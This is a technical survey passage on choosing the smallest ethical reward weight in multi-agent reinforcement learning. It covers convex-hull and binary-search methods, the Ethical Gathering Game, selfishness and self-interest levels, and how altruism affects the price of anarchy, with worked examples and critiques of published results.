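An excessive ethical weight can lead agents to neglect their own goals, so the published methods look for the smallest sufficient one. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for a low weight: very large rewards can destabilise the training of neural networks, rewards may cost something once the agents are in use, and a designer should interfere with the environment as little as possible. The cost matters only if the designer pays out the reward, for example as credits to the agents' owners, because a reward that is only a number in a simulation costs nothing.

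Because an ethical and an unethical policy tie at the threshold itself, the methods look for the threshold and add a small margin.

### One agent

The single-agent algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are optimal at some positive ethical weight.
2. Among these, select the ones with the highest ethical value.
3. Find a weight at which the selected policies beat all the others.

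For a given starting state, a policy's total value, V0 + w·Ve, is a straight line in w with intercept V0 and slope Ve. At each weight, the optimal policy is the one with the highest line, and the convex hull is the set of policies that are optimal at some weight. Since penalties and bonuses can share one weight, the algorithm needs only the part of the convex hull where their weights are equal, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the partial convex hull.

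In the public civility game, the three lines are 4.67 − 10w for throwing the garbage, 2.27 for ignoring the bin and 0.59 + 2.4w for using it. An algorithm can find them by solving the game at a few weights. The best policy is to throw the garbage at w = 0 and to use the bin at a very high weight. The lines for these two policies cross at w = 0.33, where both have a value of 1.38. Solving the game at that weight gives a better policy, ignoring the bin, which has a value of 2.27. Its line crosses the line for using the bin at w = 0.7. Solving the game there finds no better policy, so the search ends with a threshold of 0.7.

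This method, optimistic linear support, can use any ordinary single-reward algorithm to solve the game at each weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used it in 2023. In 2021 they had proposed adapting Convex Hull Value Iteration, which works from later states to earlier ones and stores a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. It takes roughly n·log n times as long as the single-reward version, where n is the number of policies in the hull.

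The third step compares the selected ethical policy with every other policy in the hull, from each state. Each comparison gives a ratio N/D of individual gain to ethical loss, and the largest ratio is the threshold. Policies outside the hull need no comparison, because some policy in the hull is at least as good at every weight. Taken literally, the published condition requires a strict inequality in every state, but this inequality cannot hold where the policies no longer differ, for example once the agent has dealt with the garbage. The condition therefore makes sense only for states where the policies differ.

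The second step selects the policies with the highest sum of penalties and bonuses. This is correct if an ethical policy exists, meaning one that maximises both parts at once. If none exists, the algorithm still selects policies and returns a weight, with no sign that its main assumption has failed. A designer can check the assumption by computing the maximum of each part separately and comparing these maxima with the selected policy's values.

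### Several agents

With several agents, the value of a policy depends on what the others do, so a policy no longer has a single line. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) deal with this by fixing the policies of all agents but one, which leaves a single-agent problem with two rewards. They do this once to find the ethical joint policy and again to find the weight:

1. Choose any joint policy as a starting point.
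2. For each agent, hold the others to the starting point and find the agent's best-ethical policy.
3. Join these policies into one joint policy, the target.
4. For each agent, hold the others to the target and compute a weight with the single-agent algorithm.
5. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

Step 2 uses a lexicographic form of value iteration. In each state, the algorithm first finds the actions with the highest ethical value, then chooses the one with the highest individual value among them. This takes no longer than ordinary value iteration, so computing the convex hulls in step 4 takes most of the time.

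The process can start from any point because it assumes a strictly best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, in which each agent's best-ethical policy is the same whatever the others do.

In a game without such an equilibrium, the joined policies may not form an equilibrium. An example is the rescue game in which both agents receive the ethical reward if the child survives. If both agents stay out at the starting point, the best-ethical policy for each is to help, so both enter the water in the target. If both help at the starting point, the best-ethical policy for each is to stay out, so the child drowns in the target. Neither target is an equilibrium when w is above 1. A designer can often catch this error with little extra computation by repeating step 2 with the target as the new starting point. If the result differs from the target, the game does not meet the assumption, but an unchanged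 result does not prove that it does.

### Why the other agents' behaviour matters

Step 4 computes each agent's weight only against agents that already behave ethically. This is enough to make the target a Nash equilibrium, but dominance requires a weight that is high enough whatever the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore add an assumption, Condition 1, that the target is a Nash equilibrium of the scalarised game if and only if it is a dominant equilibrium. Since every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, the condition adds only that the target is dominant if it is a Nash equilibrium.

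The condition means that the ratio N/D is at its maximum when the other agents behave ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend the condition with the example of a child in a shallow pond. If one rescuer is enough, an agent contributes least when the others already behave ethically. Its ethical loss from doing nothing is then smallest, so the weight it needs is highest.

This argument covers only the ethical loss, but the individual gain can also depend on what the others do. In game B, the second prisoner's dilemma, a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. The process covers only the case where the others cooperate, so it returns a weight of 1 instead of the 2 that dominance requires. Between these weights, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but cooperating is not dominant, so Condition 1 fails. In game A, where a player gains more by defecting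 against a cooperator, the process returns the correct weight of 2.

The answer can also depend on which policies the opponent may follow. The food-store game meets Condition 1 if agent 2 follows a deterministic policy, but not if it may open the store at random.

The theorem that a sufficient weight exists does not need Condition 1, but the process needs it to find that weight from a single behaviour of the others. The published proof that the process is sound just applies Condition 1, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that a particular game satisfies it.

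In a small one-step game, a designer can avoid the condition by computing the ratio against every combination of the others' actions. A Markov game usually has far too many policies for that, but computing the weight against any additional behaviour gives a valid lower limit on the dominance threshold. A natural choice is the behaviour the agents learn without an ethical reward, which gives the correct answer of 2 in game B. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plan to develop tests for whether an environment has an ethically-dominant equilibrium, but note that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games is still an open problem.

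### The Ethical Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrated the process in the Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents move on a grid of 4 × 3 cells, three of which can hold an apple. An agent picks up an apple by stepping onto its cell, and if both step there at once, the more efficient agent gets it. An empty apple cell has a 5% chance of growing an apple at each step unless an agent is standing on it. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. From any cell, agents can also donate an apple to a shared box or take one from it.

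An agent's individual reward is −1 for every step it has fewer than 10 apples, +1 for every apple it obtains and −1 for every apple it donates. Its ethical reward is −1 for trying to take an apple from the box when the agent already has 10 or more, and +0.7 for donating one when the agent has more than 10 and the box has room.

The full game can have more than five million states, so each agent works with a simplified description that includes only four levels of the agent's own supply (none, too few, exactly enough and a surplus) and four levels of the box. This reduces the number of states to 18,432, but an agent with one apple and an agent with nine look the same.

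To find the target, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues started from a joint policy in which both agents always stand still. For a box that holds five apples, they then computed a weight of 2.6 for the less efficient agent and 1.6 for the more efficient one, and used 2.6 for both. The weight was 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for a box that holds fifteen. Each calculation took about an hour on a 12-core machine.

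They argue informally that the game is solvable. They say that, whatever the other agent does, an agent should gather apples until it has enough, then never take from the box, and donate any surplus immediately while the box has room. Their argument for Condition 1 rests on a payoff table for one kind of state, in which both agents have a surplus, the box is neither full nor empty, and no apples are nearby. An agent's immediate reward in that state is as follows:

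| Action | Reward, whatever the other agent does |
|---|---|
| Donate an apple | 0.7w − 1 |
| Take an apple from the box | −w |
| Anything else | 0 |

Donating is best when 0.7w exceeds 1, that is, when w is above 1.43. All four computed weights are higher because an agent's choice also affects what it can do later. The table leaves out these effects, which can depend on the other agent.

A calculation from the published rules shows how. Suppose the more efficient agent has 11 apples, the box has room for at least two more, and the only ripe apple is in the next cell. The agent can donate before or after fetching that apple. Either way, it can donate the new apple too.

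If the other agent stands still far away, donating first is more ethical, because the first bonus arrives one step earlier. With γ = 0.8, this is worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Fetching first is better for the agent individually, since it gains an apple one step earlier and gives one away one step later. Each of these is worth 0.2, so the total is 0.4. Donating first therefore pays only if

w ≥ 0.4/0.14 = 2.86

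This is higher than any of the computed weights. The simplified states may explain the difference. Discounting may also explain it, because agents start with no apples, and at the start a reward 50 steps away is worth only about 0.00001 of its undiscounted value. In practice, an agent that fetches the apple first still donates one step later, so little is lost.

Now suppose the other agent immediately steps onto the same apple cell and stays there. If the more efficient agent donates first, it loses the apple, earns a bonus of 0.7, and can expect at most another 0.22 from apples that grow later in the other two cells. If it fetches first, it wins the apple and can donate twice, for an ethical value of 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 1.01, so fetching first is now the more ethical choice. The agents move simultaneously, so the more efficient agent can't see the other's move before choosing its own.

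So even among policies that never break the rule about taking apples, the most ethical one depends on the other agent's behaviour. When the box holds two or more apples, the more efficient agent has no ethically-dominant policy, so the game is not solvable in the strict sense. The theorem does not guarantee the results below, but they show that the computed weight can work even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

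### Results with two agents

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners in each environment for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, which took about 24 hours per environment. The agents usually chose the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one, and the learning rate fell from 0.9 to 0.05. The researchers then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps, in which about 40 apples grow on average. The table gives the average number of apples at the end of these simulations. For two agents, the Gini ratio is the difference between their holdings divided by the total, so 0 means perfect equality.

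| | Weight | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box for 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With an ethical reward, the more efficient agent gathered enough apples for itself and then began to donate. The other took from the box until it had enough, and later donated some of its surplus. Both survived in every simulation, even when the box could hold only one apple.

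The larger boxes reduced inequality without making the poorer agent better off. It ended with 12.4 apples when the box held fifteen and 15.5 when the box held one. With the largest box, more than a third of all apples were left unused in it at the end. Under the ethical reward, agents are rewarded for filling the box whether or not anyone still needs the apples, and they are forbidden to take any out once they have enough.

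With the weighted reward, the more efficient agent also ended with about five more apples than it did when the agents received both rewards and put the ethical one first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to the lexicographic learning algorithm, which is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with several agents.

### Larger games

Q-learning needs too many separate estimates to be practical in much larger games. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values and choose actions, which lets agents generalise between similar states. But its algorithms have no general guarantee of finding an equilibrium, so a weight computed with them is not guaranteed to be correct.

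Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) present a first method of this kind in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They train agents at a weight of 10, which they assume is more than enough, and use the result as an ethical reference. They then train agents without an ethical reward. For each agent, they plot the total value of the two outcomes against w and find where the lines cross. The next weight to try is the largest crossing point plus a small margin. If agents trained at that weight earn about the same returns as the reference, the search stops. Otherwise it continues from the new outcome.

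They tested the method in a larger gathering game, in which agents see only the 9 × 9 cells around them and need 15 apples to survive. The method gave a weight of 2.8 with three agents, one of them efficient, and 2.6 with five agents, two of them efficient. Both searches stopped after one step. All agents survived in every simulation at these weights, while at least one died in every simulation run without an ethical reward. The 2025 paper by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues reports the same results for five agents. The two efficient agents earned the following returns.

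| Weight in training | Agent 3, individual | Agent 3, ethical | Agent 5, individual | Agent 5, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.8 | −0.5 | −125.3 | −0.3 |
| 2.6 | −124.6 | 20.9 | −138.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | −138.0 | 20.9 | −164.7 | 15.3 |

The crossing point is about 39.3/15.6 = 2.5 for agent 5 and about 2.1 for agent 3. The table also supports using a low weight. Both agents had lower individual returns at w = 10 than at w = 2.6, with almost no change in their ethical returns. The three inefficient agents also did worse at w = 10. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison uses one trained joint policy at each weight.

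The single-agent algorithm also uses crossing lines, but there the crossing point is the weight at which the agent would switch between two policies. With several agents, the two lines represent outcomes in which everyone behaves differently, while a Nash equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by switching alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player already prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection at w = 0, so the lines don't cross at any positive weight. The search can then only raise the weight by its margin and retrain the agents each time. With a margin of 0.1 and an upper limit of 10, this could take 100 training runs, the worst case that Mayoral Macau and colleagues give for their method. The search also stops at the first weight that works, without checking whether a lower one would have been enough.

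### Searching by halves

The more recent method of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues changes both the reference and the search. It computes the reference with MALPPO, a new multi-agent lexicographic learning algorithm, so the designer no longer has to guess a weight large enough to produce ethical behaviour. During training, a shared network uses all agents' observations to estimate how well they are doing, but each agent acts on its own observations.

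A binary search for the weight starts with the interval from 0 to an upper limit, here 10. Each step trains agents using the midpoint as the weight. If their ethical returns are close enough to the reference, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. It stops when the interval is narrower than 0.2 and returns the upper end.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues applied this search to a five-agent gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. Each agent needs 40 apples within 500 steps, and the box holds 15. An efficient agent succeeds in 85% of its attempts to pick up an apple, and an inefficient one in 15%. Two agents are efficient in the first version of the game, and four are in the second. For the first version, the search accepted weights of 5 and 2.5, rejected 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and 2.34, and returned 2.5. For the second, it returned 1.72.

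They then trained new agents at these weights, using an algorithm in which each agent learns independently. The table shows how often all five agents survived.

| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic reference | 100% | 99% |
| Agents trained at the computed weight | 100% | 98% |
| Agents trained without an ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

The ethical reward made more difference in the version with fewer efficient agents, where more of the population depended on donations. Training with a different algorithm is also a test of the claim that the environment will work for outside users, but only a modest one, because the independent learners and those used in the search are both variants of proximal policy optimisation.

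During the search, weights of 5 and above lowered the agents' individual returns and raised their ethical returns only slightly. The search took a lot of compute because each version needed seven training runs, one of 80 million steps for the reference and six of about 70 million steps each for the search.

A binary search discards half the interval after each run, so it needs few runs but is sensitive to errors. If agents happen to train badly at a sufficient weight, the search rejects that weight and never returns to anything below it. If they reach an ethical equilibrium by luck at a weight where an unethical one is also stable, the search accepts the weight and moves lower. Repeating each run with different random seeds would reduce both risks, but ten seeds per weight would mean sixty runs instead of six.

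### What the test on total returns leaves out

To decide whether a weight is sufficient, the method adds up the differences between the agents' ethical returns and those of the reference. The weight passes if

|Σᵢ (Ve of agent i − Ve of agent i in the reference)| < 4

This adds the differences before taking the absolute value, so one agent's surplus can cancel another's shortfall. That matters in the version with four efficient agents. For that version, the table compares the reference with the independent learners trained at w = 1.72, using totals of the published returns.

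| | Ethical, reference | Ethical, learned | Individual, reference | Individual, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four efficient agents together | 28.2 | 29.3 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| The inefficient agent | 0.8 | 0.0 | −7.9 | −18.1 |
| All five | 29.1 | 29.3 | 67.2 | 60.4 |

By the test's measure, the two joint policies are almost identical, differing by 0.2. But the inefficient agent no longer donates anything, and its return is much lower. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. The inefficient agent still survives in nearly every simulation, so it must be taking longer to reach the survival threshold. The researchers also say that the learned policies achieve better individual returns than the reference, which is true of the efficient agents as a group but not of all five agents together.

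Checking each agent separately would help only if the tolerance of 4 were also reduced. The inefficient agent's ethical return in the reference is only 0.8, so it could never fall short by 4. An efficient agent's ethical return is about 7, so it could lose more than half of that and still pass. No test of ethical returns alone would detect the fall in the inefficient agent's individual return, even though the ethical reward in this game is meant to help such agents.

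Oddly, the absolute value also makes the test reject a weight if agents trained at that weight behave much more ethically than the reference. Agents could exceed the reference in this way because it is only an approximation.

The test also doesn't check for an equilibrium, because it compares only returns. A more direct test would keep four agents' learned policies fixed, retrain the fifth and see whether it gains. Doing this for each agent would take five more training runs per weight. Retraining each agent against others that learned without an ethical reward would also give some evidence about dominance and reveal the kind of failure that occurs in game B.

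### Other games and more values

All these multi-agent experiments use versions of the gathering game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to test their method elsewhere, but they say researchers must first build suitable multi-agent environments with ethical objectives, since none exist yet. They suggest an ethical version of the Cleanup Game. This would be a harder test, because whether an agent should stop gathering apples to clean the water supply depends on how many others are already cleaning it.

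In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) study another extension, in which a single agent should respect several ranked values. In their example, the values are safety, achievement (the agent's individual objective) and comfort, and the agent learns different behaviour depending on how the values are ranked. They also measure how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases.

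A longer ranking of values can require very large weights, since each value has to outweigh everything below it. If each of four values needs ten times the weight of the next one down, the top value needs 1,000 times the weight of the lowest. The search for a minimum is meant to avoid large weights, so computing them carefully becomes more useful as the number of values grows. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave the case of several agents with several values to future work.

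## When the added term is the welfare of the group

A designer who does not want to list good and bad acts could give every agent a stake in how well the others do by making the ethical reward the sum of all agents' individual payoffs, which economists call social welfare. This sum does not fit the published definition of an ethical reward, because it depends on every agent's action, not just on the state and the agent's own action. The theorem about finite weights therefore does not cover it directly, but the same comparison of individual gain with ethical loss still applies.

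### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, study one-step games in which each player's total payoff is

own payoff + w · social welfare

A social optimum is an outcome with the highest possible social welfare. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest w at which some social optimum is a deterministic Nash equilibrium.

To calculate it, suppose the players are at a social optimum and one of them would gain individually by switching. Apt and Schäfer call the following ratio the appeal factor of the switch:

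individual gain of the player who switches / social welfare lost

The appeal factor of a switch is the ratio N/D from the earlier sections, with social welfare as the ethical value. A social optimum is an equilibrium when w is at least the highest appeal factor of any profitable switch by a single player. If there are several social optima, the one that needs the lowest weight determines the selfishness level.

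The ratio has no finite value if a player can gain by moving from one social optimum to another, because the welfare lost is then zero. Apt and Schäfer call a social optimum stable if no player can gain in this way. They prove that a finite game has a finite selfishness level exactly when it has a stable social optimum, so a finite game with only one social optimum always has a finite level. The guessing game described earlier has no finite level if one player wins what the other loses, because every outcome is then a social optimum and the loser could always win by switching.

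Multiplying everyone's payoffs by 10 does not change the selfishness level, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. It does change the weight on an act-based ethical reward, so the selfishness level is easier to compare across games. Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level of several standard games.

| Game | Selfishness level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs c and gives b to each other player | c / (b(n − 1) − c) | For c = 1 and b = 2: 1 with two players, 0.06 with ten |
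| Public goods game, where the group multiplies contributions by k < n and shares them equally | (1 − k/n) / (k − 1) | For k = 2: 0.5 with four players, 0.8 with ten |
| Traveller's dilemma with bonus b | (b − 1) / 2 | For b = 5: 2 |
| Sharing the cost of facilities, one per player | At most half the ratio of the highest to the lowest cost, minus 1 (or 0 if this is negative) | For a ratio of 6: at most 2 |
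| Tragedy of the commons, Cournot competition, Bertrand competition | Infinite | |

More players make the prisoner's dilemma easier to solve and the public goods game harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator benefits each additional player by the full amount b, so defecting reduces total welfare more in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 always produces k in total, but the contributor's share shrinks as the group grows.

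In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, each receives it. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus a bonus b, and the other receives the lower number minus b. Total welfare is highest when both name 100. If one player switches to 99, that player gains b − 1 and total welfare falls from 200 to 198, which gives the ratio in the table.

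The games in the last row have continuous choices. In the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and each unit taken is worth 1 minus the total fraction taken, or nothing if the total exceeds 1. Welfare is highest, at 0.25, when the players take half of the resource between them. Suppose two players take a quarter each and one of them takes an extra amount d. That player gains 0.25d − d², and welfare falls by only d². The appeal factor is therefore

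0.25/d − 1

which is 24 for d = 0.01 and 249 for d = 0.001. No finite weight is enough to deter every small increase, for the same reason that no finite weight stopped the agent from drawing water from the shared well.

The welfare term can still improve outcomes when the level is infinite. With two players, the symmetric equilibrium in which both get something yields 89% of the maximum welfare at w = 0, 98% at w = 1 and 99.9% at w = 10. The more serious problem is another equilibrium, in which both players try to take everything and get nothing. It exists at every weight because neither player can improve anyone's payoff by taking less while the other still tries to take everything.

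Firms compete on quantity in the Cournot model and on price in the Bertrand model. Apt and Schäfer count only the firms' profits as social welfare, so the optimum is what a cartel would choose, with higher prices than under competition. No finite weight on welfare achieves this optimum, and a designer should probably be glad, because a welfare term promotes the interests of the agents it counts, possibly at the expense of everyone else.

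### Games A and B with a welfare term

In game A, two cooperators have a total welfare of 6, a cooperator and a defector have 5, and two defectors have 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and reduces total welfare by 1, so the selfishness level is 2. In game B, the three totals are 6, 4 and 4. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 and reduces total welfare by 2, so the selfishness level is 0.5.

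Game B is easier as measured by the selfishness level, but that measure covers only switches away from the social optimum. The comparison changes when all deterministic equilibria are included.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | up to 1/3 | at every weight |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 1/3 to 2 | never |
| Both cooperate | 2 and above | 0.5 and above |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in game B because a player who switches to cooperation alone does not raise the group's welfare. The other player's payoff rises from 2 to 4 and the switcher's falls from 2 to 0, so the sum stays at 4. With the welfare term included, the switcher's payoff falls from 2 + 4w to 4w, a loss of 2 whatever the value of w.

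If social welfare is the ethical value, mutual defection in game B counts as a best-ethical equilibrium. When the other player defects, both actions lead to the same welfare, so both are ethical, and defecting is better for the individual player. In a game like this, the designer's formal goal does not exclude the outcome the designer wanted to avoid.

A reward for the act of cooperating removes mutual defection from game B at any weight above 2, because the reward goes even to a lone cooperator. Adding even a small reward of this kind to the welfare term can have the same effect. If the ethical reward is social welfare plus 0.1 for cooperating, a lone cooperator gains 0.1w in ethical reward for a sacrifice of 2, so cooperation is dominant from w = 20.

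Without such a bonus, a higher welfare weight still makes cooperation less risky in game B. A player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so with a probability above

2 / (1 + 2w)

This falls from 40% at w = 2 to about 10% at w = 10. Learners that start with uncertain expectations are therefore more likely to end up cooperating, as in the stag-hunt experiments with prosocial agents. But if both agents already defect consistently, neither has a reason to stop.

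Apt and Schäfer considered an alternative measure, the smallest weight at which every equilibrium is a social optimum, but did not find it very promising because it is often infinite. In their example, two players receive 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at every weight, although the selfishness level is 0. An infinite value is still useful to a designer who does not control how the agents learn, because it means that no welfare weight rules out every bad equilibrium.

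### Sharing rewards instead of adding them

A welfare term can be a new reward or a redistribution of existing ones. Apt and Schäfer show that the two versions lead to the same choices. With n players, dividing each total payoff by 1 + wn changes nobody's preferences, and the players' payoffs then add up to the original social welfare. The result is an exchange in which each player keeps a share

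s = (1 + w) / (1 + wn)

of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others.

In game A, w = 2 corresponds to each player keeping 60% of their own payoff. Two cooperators still get 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator keeps 60% of 5, which is also 3. If the designer instead added twice the social welfare to each player's payoff, two cooperators would get 15 each. The players would behave the same way, but the designer would have to supply 24 units of new reward.

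This difference matters when somebody has to pay the reward. Redistribution costs the designer nothing, but someone has to enforce the transfers. An agent that earns more than the others' average gives away more than it receives, so its owner may not agree to the exchange.

As w rises, s falls towards 1/n, the value at which every agent receives the average payoff. In game B, a lone cooperator therefore never receives more than 2, half of the total of 4, and it would also get 2 by defecting.

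### Estimating the threshold in Markov games

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of exchange to longer games. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all agents still prefer to cooperate. It is low when the dilemma is difficult, unlike the selfishness level, which is low when the dilemma is easy.

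Their standard is also stricter than that of Apt and Schäfer, because they want cooperation to be dominant and not merely an equilibrium. They compare only two kinds of policy, cooperative and defecting. To count as a social dilemma, a game must meet three conditions:

- An agent raises total reward by cooperating, whatever the others do.
- An agent is individually better off defecting in at least some situations.
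- Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The first condition ensures a solution exists, because agents with equal shares maximise total reward. It also excludes game B, where a lone cooperator does not change the total reward.

Players can cooperate partially, so a game may have more than one threshold. Willis and colleagues show this with a public goods game in which the first part of each contribution is multiplied by a larger factor than the rest. With ten players and factors of 5 and 2, players who keep more than 50% of their rewards contribute nothing. Those who keep between 20% and 50% contribute only the more productive part, and those who keep less than 20% contribute everything.

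In larger games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents:

1. They train one agent alone and then add others until the group is complete. Each agent learns from its own reward.
2. They continue training while the agents keep progressively smaller shares of their rewards, down to an equal split.
3. They compare the group's total reward at each share and choose the largest share whose total is not statistically worse than the best one.

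The agents start out selfish to make the test stronger. If they still learn to cooperate at some share, a selfish equilibrium probably no longer exists at that share. Agents that started out cooperative might keep cooperating at a share where selfish agents would never begin.

The experiments used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left in a patch and not at all once it is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Externality Mushrooms has five agents. The table shows the average total reward in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with the equivalent weight on social welfare calculated from the shares.

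| Share kept | Equivalent w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.25 | 208 | |
| 33% | 0.5 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 0.67 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 1.5 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | 3 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimate a self-interest level of between 29% and 33% for Commons Harvest and between 25% and 29% for Clean Up. At 29%, each agent gives about 12% of its reward to each of the six others. The equivalent welfare weights are between 0.5 and 0.67 for Commons Harvest and between 0.67 and 1 for Clean Up.

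The difference between the two games is uncertain. Each average comes from five training runs, and the test rejects a share if its p-value is below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value for keeping 29% was 0.06, so with the more common threshold of 0.05, the test would have accepted this share and the two games would have had the same estimated level.

The method also measures cooperation against the best result the agents learned, which may be well below the true optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a sufficient exchange still collected less in total than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

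The agents' behaviour in Clean Up suggests why sharing works. Before the exchange, three agents in one recorded run cleaned the river at first but left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, because it received part of the reward for every apple the others picked. Without these transfers, an agent that only cleaned would receive no reward.

Willis and colleagues also trained new groups of agents that had previously only played alone. These agents also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated level, but more slowly. The threshold therefore depends on the starting point, as it does in game B. In both games, groups trained at the estimated level earned more than groups with an equal split, possibly because an agent can more easily learn which of its actions are useful if it keeps more of its own reward. In the gathering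 game, too, an unnecessarily high ethical weight reduced the agents' individual returns.

Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms, where eating green mushrooms rather than red ones is the better choice even for a selfish agent. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so red gives the eater more at first. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Agents trained in the full group from the start failed to discover this and ate almost only red ones. Their poor results, which looked like a social dilemma, came from a learning problem that giving more weight to the others' rewards would not have solved.

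### How altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse

Adding a welfare term can also create a bad equilibrium in a game where selfish players have none. Researchers measure this risk by the price of anarchy, which, in games where players minimise costs, is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer et al., 2011) calculates how this ratio changes when players also care about the total cost.

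A four-player version of their main example shows the mechanism. Each player needs one of two facilities, and the users of a facility share its cost equally. The cheap facility costs 1 and the expensive one costs 8. Suppose all four use the expensive one and pay 2 each.

A selfish player would switch to the cheap facility and pay 1 instead of 2. That leaves fewer players to share the other facility's cost of 8, so they have even more reason to switch. Eventually all four use the cheap facility and pay 0.25 each. This is the social optimum and the only deterministic equilibrium among selfish players.

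Now suppose each player also counts the total cost, with weight w. The first player to switch still saves 1, but the other three keep paying for the expensive facility, so the total cost rises from 8 to 9. At w = 1, this increase cancels the saving, and at higher weights the player strictly prefers to stay. The group would save 7 if all four moved, but no player can make that happen alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to use the expensive facility at every weight from 1 upwards, even though the total cost is eight times what is necessary.

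The selfishness level of this game is 0, because the social optimum is an equilibrium without any added term. A designer who adds a high welfare weight as a precaution would only make a bad outcome stable. Raising the weight further eventually removes the new unethical equilibrium in the gift game, but not in this one.

In general, the worst equilibrium with n players can be worse than the optimum by a factor of n(1 + w). The effect differs between types of game, and the next table gives the factor by which the worst equilibrium can fall short of the optimum in each. In a linear congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and each resource has a delay proportional to its number of users, possibly plus a fixed delay. In a valid utility game, players choose resources to serve the group, and each additional resource contributes less. Chen and colleagues credit the formulas for both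 kinds of congestion game to Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*.

| Type of game | w = 0 | w = 1 | Very high w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing with n players | n | 2n | no limit |
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each from the same list (deterministic equilibria only) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
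| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Altruistic players consider how a switch would affect everyone else, so they may stay in a bad arrangement that selfish players would leave. The same concern makes good arrangements more stable. In linear congestion games, the best equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum when players are selfish and at most 1.33 times the optimum at w = 1, and it approaches the optimum as w rises. These figures describe the worst game of each type, so they do not imply that altruism is harmful in a typical game.

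The improvement in the third row disappears if players may choose at random. Suppose two drivers each pick one of two roads by tossing a coin, and each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road. The total delay is 2 if they pick different roads and 4 if they pick the same one, so the average is 3. When one driver chooses at random, the other's choice makes no difference to either driver's expected delay. Tossing a coin is therefore an equilibrium at every level of altruism, and its expected total delay is 1.5 times the lowest possible. With as many roads as drivers, this ratio approaches 2 as the number of drivers grows.

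Concern for others can also leave a game without any deterministic equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik find in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that such equilibria are often absent when delays can take any form, and that deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. With linear delays, a deterministic equilibrium exists even if some players are more altruistic than others.

### Concern for others and concern for fairness

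Social welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so an agent with a welfare term always values its own payoff more than anyone else's. Its own payoff has a weight of 1 + w in total, and each other agent's has a weight of w. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person weighs their own payoff against another's. It is often expressed as an angle θ:

cos θ · own payoff + sin θ · other's payoff

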